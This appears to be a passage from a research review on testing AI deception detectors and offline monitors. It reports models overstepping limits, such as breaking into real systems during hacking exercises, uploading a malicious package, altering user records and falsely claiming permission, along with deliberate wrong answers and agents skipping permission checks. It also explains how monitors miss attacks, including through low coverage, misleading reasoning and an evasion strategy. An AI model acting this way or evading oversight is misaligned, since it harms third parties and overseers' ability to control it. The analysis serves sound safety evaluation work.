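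Gemma 3 27B's answers in an early version of another test give a different reason to doubt the deceptive label. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. An attempt to fool the user would presumably not have included that explanation.

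MASK can also miss deception because it checks only one statement per scenario. In one case, a model was asked whether a church's staff knew about rodents in the building. It admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details, including a professional pest control service. MASK labeled the answer honest, while a language model that read the whole transcript labeled it deceptive. When Smith and colleagues inspected such disagreements, they frequently sided with the language model. They note that these errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing the overall honesty of different models.

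A company may still want to catch role-play, since an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. But detecting role-play is a different task from detecting an intent to deceive.

### Prompts that change beliefs

Evaluators often establish a model's belief in a neutral conversation and assume the belief still holds under pressure. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then tried to get it to drop the new identity.

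After a MASK prompt, saying "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made the model call itself Gemini again. After the Qwen prompt, getting the same result took either long questioning with convincing evidence or contrived prompts. If the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the simple request was enough.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake, though it would be labeled a lie if the label were based on Gemini's usual identity. They rejected the possibility that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the "pretend" version did not have the same effect. That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model could obey both prompts and treat only the pretense as temporary.

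### Workarounds and what they leave unsolved

**Known falsehoods.** Evaluators can ignore intent and label a statement deceptive only if the model believes it is false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this approach for their training set of 163,016 transcripts, mostly with replies that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. For these replies, the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with Claude Fable 5's judgments under a similar definition, so the estimate would miss errors that Claude Fable 5 also makes.

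This label leaves out misleading statements that are literally true. A follow-up question can partly fix that, because an agent that has concealed something must either admit it or say something false. Role-play remains a problem. von Klinski and colleagues count false answers given in character as lies, because users see the same false content either way. This is a sensible target for a falsehood detector, but success on it doesn't show that the detector can identify intent.

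If a model's written reasoning says it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But an evaluator who relies on such statements will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its plan. The test then can't distinguish a monitor that detects deception from one that only detects statements about deception. Later models may also state their plans less often.

The labeling rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes deception the model was told to commit from deception it initiated itself. The label is "none" when the evidence fits an innocent explanation as well as a deceptive one. This rule is careful, but the paper then counts "none" as not deceptive. For testing a monitor, it would be better to exclude these doubtful cases and report how many there were.

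Researchers can train a model to hold a secret and deny it. Smith and colleagues object that this training shapes what the model says and may only teach it to deny the secret by reflex, so researchers still have to check whether the model believes what it denies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

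Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the secret while their answers deny it. They also tested some of the secrets indirectly. For example, when the secret was that the user is female, they had the model translate into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models used the gender it had learned in 78% of such cases.

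Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. On the trained models this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Their AUROCs fell less, to between 0.62 and 0.75, so poorly placed thresholds caused part of the loss. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the training data had been filtered to include only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which favors such a judge. Proving that a model is lying also requires already having some way to detect the lie, and this circularity is hard to avoid.

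**Cases from real situations.** An agent's actions can contradict what it says. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying agents that cheat on tasks, but behavior in real situations also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those situations at all.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but point out that nobody can confirm this without some strategic cases to test it on.

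### What detectors do with broader labels

Other researchers have used broader labels. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes perform near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

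Detection varies greatly with the type of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four of the datasets. These are the AUROCs for a logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B, at two depths in the network:

| Lie | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probe trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
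| Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that something in the activations separates the classes, though it could be an artifact of the dataset. In the last row, the probe ranked most lies as more honest than the honest answers.

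Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest a reason. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the last dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Labeling a reply a lie whenever it denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that associates such denials with honesty would therefore score far below 0.5.

Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all with the same wording: "I do not know the answer." Three detectors based on role-play by honest and deceptive characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which random directions in the activations could also reach. A detector built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer scored 0.793. It also worked on Mistral, but it barely beat chance on Qwen and failed on a small sample from Gemma.

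*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single probe could detect different kinds of deception. A standard probe on Gemma 2 9B, trained by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 on one part of MASK to 0.984 on the false-identity lies. The alternative probe that did best overall averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

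That last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the probes using the same data. When they generated new cases of 16 known types, the probe meant for the type ranked in the top three for only 8 types. They recommend choosing probes for the specific kinds of deception an organization fears, which seems reasonable if it knows them in advance. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

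Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and found that the best choice changed with the dataset and the depth, and that a mixture of all three was never best. Their training sample had only 1,000 examples and they ran no significance tests, so this is weak evidence against varied training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues, however, found that performance kept improving as they added data from 28 varied sources.

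Results on agents vary similarly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. When the target also included concealment and equivocation, recall at a 2% false positive rate was 35.9%.

The most encouraging result comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who report success with hidden goals in a setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. Two models gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording can't explain this, but the probe might be detecting that the model recognizes its own goal rather than that it is lying about it.

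### How wrong labels distort recall

Suppose an evaluator has 100 cases labeled deceptive, but 20 of them are role-play with no intent to deceive. The measured recall is then

measured recall = 0.8 × recall on real deception + 0.2 × share of role-play flagged

Whether this is too high or too low depends on what the detector responds to. The numbers here are invented:

| Detector responds to | Real deception flagged, of 80 | Role-play flagged, of 20 | Measured recall | True recall |
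|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead | 72 | 1 | 73% | 90% |
| False statements | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Fictional style | 40 | 20 | 60% | 50% |

The labels make the intent detector look worse than it is, because the evaluator counts its correct decisions about role-play as misses, and they make the fictional-style detector look better than it is. They also reverse the order of the top two detectors, so a company that wanted to catch strategic deception would choose the wrong one.

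The error in measured recall equals the mislabeled share of cases multiplied by the difference between the detector's flag rates on mislabeled and truly deceptive cases. If the evaluator knows only that a fifth of the cases are role-play and that measured recall is 80%, the true recall could be anywhere from 75% (if the detector flagged all the role-play) to 100% (if it flagged none). Sorting out the role-play cases and reporting them separately would narrow that range, but collecting more cases with the same fault would not.

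A fifth is a plausible assumption. Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the Llama answers in the hazardous multiple-choice dataset of Liars' Bench. It disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but spot checks of the questions suggested that about a third might have faulty answer keys.

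Lies mislabeled as honest limit how low a false positive rate anyone can measure. If 0.74% of the transcripts labeled honest in a test were really lies and a detector caught 90% of those lies, its measured false positive rate would be at least 0.67%, even if it never flagged a truly honest transcript. Nobody could use such a test to verify rates like 0.01%, which matter when deception is rare.

### Where the two camps disagree

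Both sides agree that current detectors transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another, but they disagree about what a good score on broader labels would show. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will help auditors find bad behavior, which only requires it to respond to something that accompanies lying. The stronger hope is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it has no hidden goal. Broad labels are adequate for the weaker hope, as long as the test cases resemble those the detector will meet in use. Smith and colleagues' objections seem right for the stronger hope, which Cooney and colleagues also consider well out of reach for current methods.

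An experiment could test how much the difference in labels matters. It would take tasks where an agent makes a false report without being told to, and repeat each one with a single change. In one version the reader can already see the truth, in another the agent gains nothing from the false report, and in a third the prompt says the scenario is fictional. If the agent misleads mainly when the reader doesn't know the truth and the agent gains from the false report, those cases are good candidates for strategic deception.

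The evaluator would then train a detector only on known falsehoods and compare its recall on these cases with its recall on role-play and trained reflexes. Similar recall would support using broader labels, while much lower recall on role-play and trained reflexes would support Smith and colleagues' view. The main difficulty is that any change to the prompt may also change what the agent believes.

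Smith and colleagues suggest another approach that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the time, the detector helps. The detector would have to work across several different games, since in any single one it might only learn which role has a reason to lie. It would also have to help more than reading the opponent's reasoning does. A skeptic could still call the bluffing role-play, since it is part of the game.

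## Records of deployed monitors and real incidents

Companies that monitor their own agents have evidence that no constructed test can supply, including the number of alerts a monitor raised over months of ordinary work and transcripts of real incidents. Few publish this evidence. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, identifies only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have released information about their offline monitoring (review after the agent has acted).

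### OpenAI's first five months

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, assigns a category and a severity level, and passes suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the results for the first five months and tens of millions of transcripts:

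- Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups.
- About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff.
- No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.
- The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that might have gone unnoticed.

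These figures are most informative about false alarms. If the total was 20 million transcripts, the monitor raised a moderate alert on 1 in 20,000. Even if every alert had been false, the false positive rate for moderate alerts would be 0.005%, far below the 1% common in research. People had about 46 moderate alerts a week to review.

Coverage was very high, but the uncovered 0.1% of 20 million transcripts is still 20,000, and agents in unusual local setups may do riskier work than average.

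None of the figures measures how often a monitor misses misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure this rate on open-ended real traffic. Its monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company says this test is easier than real use in several ways.

GovAI argues that agreement with employee reports is weak evidence of the monitor's recall if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose that of 100 bad transcripts, 40 are obvious and 60 are subtle, and employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones would flag every reported case, but its recall would be 46%. The comparison would give a fair estimate only if employees were as likely to report the cases the monitor misses as the ones it catches.

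### What an empty top category can mean

The top category could be empty because OpenAI's agents did not scheme, because the monitor missed severe cases, or because it caught them and graded them as moderate. The first explanation may well be true. If the monitor graded severe cases as moderate, a person would probably have seen them anyway.

The number of severe cases that could have gone unseen depends on the monitor's recall at the top severity level. If the monitor catches each case independently with probability r, it misses all K cases with probability (1 − r)^K. The table shows the largest K for which that probability is at least 5%.

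| Recall at the top level | Severe cases compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

This calculation does not depend on the number of transcripts. Reading tens of millions of them makes the rate of severe misbehavior look tiny, but doesn't make it less likely that the monitor missed a few cases. A monitor that never used its top level would also have left that category empty. OpenAI could address this by reporting how many of its staged severe cases the monitor rated at the top level.

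Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a reason to find a clean record more reassuring. A model willing to attack at all would probably do so repeatedly, which would give a monitor several chances to catch it. Even a model that set its attack rate to maximize the chance of attacking exactly once would do so only about 37% of the time over many opportunities. If a model attacked five times, a monitor with 70% recall would raise at least one alert 99.8% of the time.

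That figure assumes that the misses are independent, which is the weak point of the argument. Suppose instead that the monitor always catches 70% of attack types and never catches the other 30%. A model that repeated one type five times would still have a 30% chance of going undetected. In one of the real incidents described below, a monitor missed almost every action in a very long run, apparently for the same reason each time.

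An absence of flags can also mean that flags were not being recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for dangerous biology requests were off for its data-labeling contractors, across about 133 million exchanges. These classifiers look for misuse by people, not misbehavior by AI, but a misbehavior monitor could fail in the same way. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's report, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it still had. Excluding deliberate tests, that classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's inference that the incident makes it more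 likely that other undiscovered problems of this kind exist.

### Verification bias in deployment records

Reviewers normally check only the transcripts that a monitor flags. This fills in half of the four-cell table of errors and leaves the other half blank. Here is an invented example with 20 million transcripts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 200 | Unknown |
| Benign | 800 | The rest of 19,999,000 |

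Precision is 200/1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is about 0.004%, and the blank cell hardly affects it, because almost all unflagged transcripts are benign. But recall depends entirely on the blank cell:

| Bad transcripts not flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.004% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 0.004% |

Even 2,000 misses would be only 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts, so people would be unlikely to come across them by chance. Evaluators who count only the misses they happen to hear about will record too few and overstate the monitor's recall. This is verification bias, and reducing it requires checking unflagged transcripts, however long the record is.

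The same bias affects estimates of how often models misbehave. In its April report, Anthropic says its offline monitoring showed Mythos Preview being dishonest about its actions, or making them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs). If the monitoring caught only a tenth of such cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.002%, which is ten times higher but still low.

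### Anthropic's tests of its offline monitoring

In April, Anthropic's pipeline had two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. One read only the agent's output, including its reasoning, while the other also read the prompt. A second stage removed common kinds of false alarm and summarized the rest, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

Anthropic had recently changed the monitor that reads prompts so that it reasons in writing before giving its verdict. These are some of the test results before and after the change:

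| Transcripts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Staged by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal cases of reckless behavior or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| MonitorBench, hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 68% | 63% |
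| Best strategy found by a METR tester | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The new version flags more than three times as much ordinary traffic as the old one (last row), so part of its improvement on synthetic transcripts may just come from being stricter. Anthropic did not compare the versions at the same false positive rate.

The seven internal cases are the closest in the table to natural ones, and they are a fairer test because Anthropic had often found them without the pipeline's help. The new version caught 5 of the 7, a lower rate than on the synthetic transcripts. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%, so recall on such cases could easily be as high as on the synthetic ones.

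A METR tester spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitor and found a strategy that it almost never caught. This shows that the worst case is very bad, but not how often an agent would do anything similar. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses without being told about them.

The second stage discards 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flags and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. To test this stage, Anthropic inserted the five staged transcripts into one day's traffic, and four came through, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 28% to 99%. Because the number of summaries is roughly fixed, recall probably also depends on how much other material is flagged that week. Anthropic regularly updates the filters without measuring how the changes affect recall.

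Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not escalate either one to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage focuses on the risks considered most serious.

### Coverage and the chance of seeing an incident

A monitor can't catch what it doesn't read. ai.rud.is lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors covered, as given in the August report:

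| Traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

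An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People found out when they noticed that the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Testing a monitor's recall would not have predicted this miss, because the agents' activity never reached a monitor.

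Sampling at a low rate does less damage to detection when runs are long. If a pipeline reads a random share s of individual actions and flags a share f of the bad ones it reads, the chance of at least one flag in a run with n bad actions is 1 − (1 − sf)^n.

| Share of actions read | Share of those flagged | Run with 100 bad actions | Run with 1,881 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
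| 0.2% | 50% | 10% | 85% |
| 25% | 1% | 22% | 99% |
| 25% | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The longer run is the same length as the worst incident described below, although not every action in that incident was harmful. At 0.2% coverage, a monitor that flagged half the actions would probably still have raised an alert, but one that flagged 1% probably would not have. A single flag also has to pass the second stage.

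### Incidents that monitoring did not find

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a secret. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

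The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would have caught the incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts the company's claim that it would notice serious misbehavior.

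The criticism seems fair for the whole system, but it gives little evidence of how well the monitors recognize misbehavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind the August report's higher risk rating all came from traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

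The first search for incidents also missed one. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The company had used an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which models also had access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

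Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The search is a serious attempt to fill in the blank cell of the table, and its results make it unlikely that many more incidents of the same kind occurred. Its recall is still uncertain, because finding all 4 known incidents is compatible with a true recall as low as 40%. Those incidents were also an easy test, since the people who designed the search knew what they looked like. The search provides almost no evidence about other kinds of incident, because its first stage would have discarded any misbehavior that left no trace of internet access, such as sabotage inside the company's own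 systems.

### Replaying the incidents through monitors

Anthropic next tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents if the monitors had been running. This is one of the few published tests on serious cases that arose naturally.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation.
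- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated party's system. It stopped when it realized that the system was real.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
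|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, reading the reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% of actions | No figure given | Flagged nothing |

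The offline monitor is designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. On the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's statements about a simulation led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The reasoning had the opposite effect on the internal model's transcript, where the monitor flagged the incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to see from the actions alone. A company that tested its monitor on only one of these incidents would draw the wrong conclusion about whether monitors should read reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

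Flagging about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run would produce roughly 19 flags. In April, an earlier version of the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If the newer version behaves similarly, it flagged an attack on real systems at about the same rate as ordinary work, so the flag rate would not distinguish the two.

The cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three runs, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, to a prompt that described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. They detect hacking, which was the assigned task, so flagging these runs doesn't show that they can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because both flag too much. A fairer test would also give the classifiers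 runs of the same exercises in which the models stayed within bounds, and compare the flag rates.

Auto mode had the opposite problem with the internal model. Auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and Anthropic thinks the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

A replay of a blocking monitor also can't show what the agent would have done after the first block. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting the models from the blocked step. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic did not run enough tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

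Anthropic reports that the blocking monitors it has built since the incidents reliably catch these behaviors. The monitors should help prevent a repeat, but this result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of incidents, because the company built them with these behaviors in mind.

### Where simulations differ from the real cases

Auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents, so the 95% interval for its recall is 9% to 99%. To get more cases, Anthropic simulated similar incidents and used them to compare its models.

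In a capture-the-flag simulation, an automated tester gave each model a task it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doubts that the absolute rates mean much, because the tester tries to provoke misbehavior and nobody knows how often real work creates similar conditions.

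In every run where these models did serious harm, they had said that the environment, or at least the people in it, was not real. This was true in the simulation but false in the Mythos 5 incident, where there was plenty of evidence against it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

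This confound also affects tests of monitors. If a monitor reads "this is a simulation" and lets the action pass, its judgment is reasonable in a simulated test but dangerous on the open internet. Labeling the simulated run as bad penalizes the monitor for a correct judgment, while labeling it as benign rewards the behavior that made the offline monitor miss the Mythos 5 attack. More realistic simulations would help, but they become harder to build as models and monitors get better at recognizing simulations.

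The simulations also left out a kind of case that really occurred, in which Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real and claimed to have permission. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, the model acknowledged that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed authorization 75% of the time. A test set made only from the simulated attacks by Mythos 5 and its successors would contain many false claims that nothing is real and might contain few false claims of permission, and adding more simulated runs would not correct that imbalance.

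### Records that go out of date

A deployment record may describe a combination of model, monitor and instructions that no longer exists, because monitors and the agents they watch change equally fast. For example, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 in its prompt-reading monitor between April and the September replay.

Acting on alerts also changes the record. One of OpenAI's agents got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before accepting the restriction. IT Brief UK reports that the developer's instructions had encouraged this, and that similar incidents became less frequent after OpenAI rewrote them. A fall in alerts may therefore reflect better-behaved agents, a less sensitive monitor, or both. Running each new monitor on a fixed set of old transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

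Even the labels on real incidents can change. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

### What companies could report

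GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how well either company's offline monitoring works overall. It makes five recommendations, some of which the companies already partly follow:

1. **Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment.** OpenAI gives a single figure of more than 99.9% for its internal coding agents, and Anthropic gives sampling rates by type of traffic.
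2. **Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer.** GovAI says that Anthropic reports only how often monitors flag such attacks. The April test in which 4 of 5 came through the second stage is an exception, though a very small one.
3. **Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.** People make mistakes at this stage too. In a related process, Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false alarms.
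4. **Report the time between an attack and its detection.** OpenAI's 30 minutes is the time until the monitor reads a transcript. For Anthropic's incidents, detection took up to about seven months.
5. **Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a misaligned model might really attempt.** Otherwise the shares in the second and third recommendations mean little.

The first three figures can be multiplied together if each is a share of the attacks that the previous stage passed on. Suppose monitors read 90% of the relevant traffic and flag 95% of the attacks in it, the second stage passes on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. Only about 62% of attacks would then lead to any action, so a company that published the 95% alone would mislead readers even though the figure is accurate. The simplest way to get the overall figure is to insert test cases at the start, including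 in deployments with poor coverage, and count how many of them reviewers escalate.

None of the five recommendations includes reporting the number of false alarms, which outsiders would also need to tell whether one monitor is better than another or just flags more actions.

The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow because nobody has a large set of real attacks to compare with. But Anthropic already has most of what it would need for a small check. It could run the offline monitor on its simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident and compare the flag rates with those from the real transcript, which were 1% with the model's reasoning and 50% without it. If the monitor flagged most of the simulated attacks when it could read the reasoning, then synthetic cases of this kind would greatly overestimate recall. Rates similar to the real ones would be only mildly encouraging, because the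 comparison would rest on a single real run.

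## How well people review what monitors flag

When a monitor reads transcripts after the work is done, its flags help only if someone opens the flagged transcript, recognizes the misbehavior and escalates it to people who can act. Misbehavior that a reviewer dismisses does as much harm as misbehavior that the monitor never flagged, so a company needs to know the recall of the monitor and human review combined.

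### Recall of the whole pipeline

Suppose a company's monitors read 99% of the bad transcripts and flag 90% of those. A second filter passes 80% of the flagged bad transcripts to reviewers, who escalate 50% of them. The company then catches 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 36%, of the bad transcripts.

Better review could raise the total more than a better monitor could. If reviewers escalated 75% instead of 50%, the total would rise to 53%, whereas a monitor that flagged every bad transcript would raise it only to 40%.

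If separate teams each test their own stage on a fresh mixture of cases, instead of on what the previous stage passed on, the product can be wrong, because the same cases tend to be easy or hard at every stage. In this invented example, half the bad transcripts are blatant and half are subtle:

| Kind of case | Monitor flags | Filter keeps | Reviewers escalate | Caught, at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
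| Blatant | 100% | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Subtle | 80% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Equal mixture | 90% | 80% | 50% | 47% |

The averages in the last row are the same as before, so multiplying them again gives 36%. The pipeline actually catches 47% overall, but it does very poorly on subtle cases. Following the same test cases through every stage and reporting each kind separately would show both results.

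Human review can also raise recall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending only the flagged cases to people added about 15% to recall at a false positive rate of 1%, but it gives only this summary figure. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch what the monitor missed, so the gain presumably comes from loosening the monitor's threshold and having people clear the extra false alarms, which works only if they can tell false alarms from real ones.

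### Auditors of sabotaged research

The best evidence on how well people review long records of AI research is discouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a misaligned AI system. The researcher ran 10 new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated most of them while trying to reach a wrong main conclusion without getting caught, which produced 10 benign and 12 sabotaged records.

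Twenty-five auditors with varying experience then did 104 audits, each on one record and limited to 90 minutes of active work. They had the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands. They could also use AI agents and rerun experiments with no limit on computing costs. Nearly all of them also received two audits by Claude Opus 4.8 of the same record. At the end, they gave a probability that the record was sabotaged and up to five guesses about how.

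The auditors' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with both guessing and a moderately useful ability. AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the interval for that change includes zero. By average squared error, their probabilities were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

The next table shows what would happen if a company escalated every record above a given probability. The last column gives the precision calculated for a population in which 1% of records are sabotaged.

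| Auditor's probability of sabotage | Sabotaged audits flagged, of 55 | Benign audits flagged, of 49 | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% | 45 | 36 | 1.1% |
| At least 50% | 30 | 17 | 1.6% |
| At least 54% | 28 | 15 | 1.7% |
| At least 70% | 12 | 10 | 1.1% |

At the 50% threshold, an auditor's suspicion would raise the chance of sabotage from 1% to only 1.6%. Auditors who put the chance of sabotage at 70% or more were about as likely to be looking at a benign record as a sabotaged one, so greater confidence did not help much. Only two audits reached 90%, and both were of sabotaged records, but that is far too few to show that high confidence is reliable.

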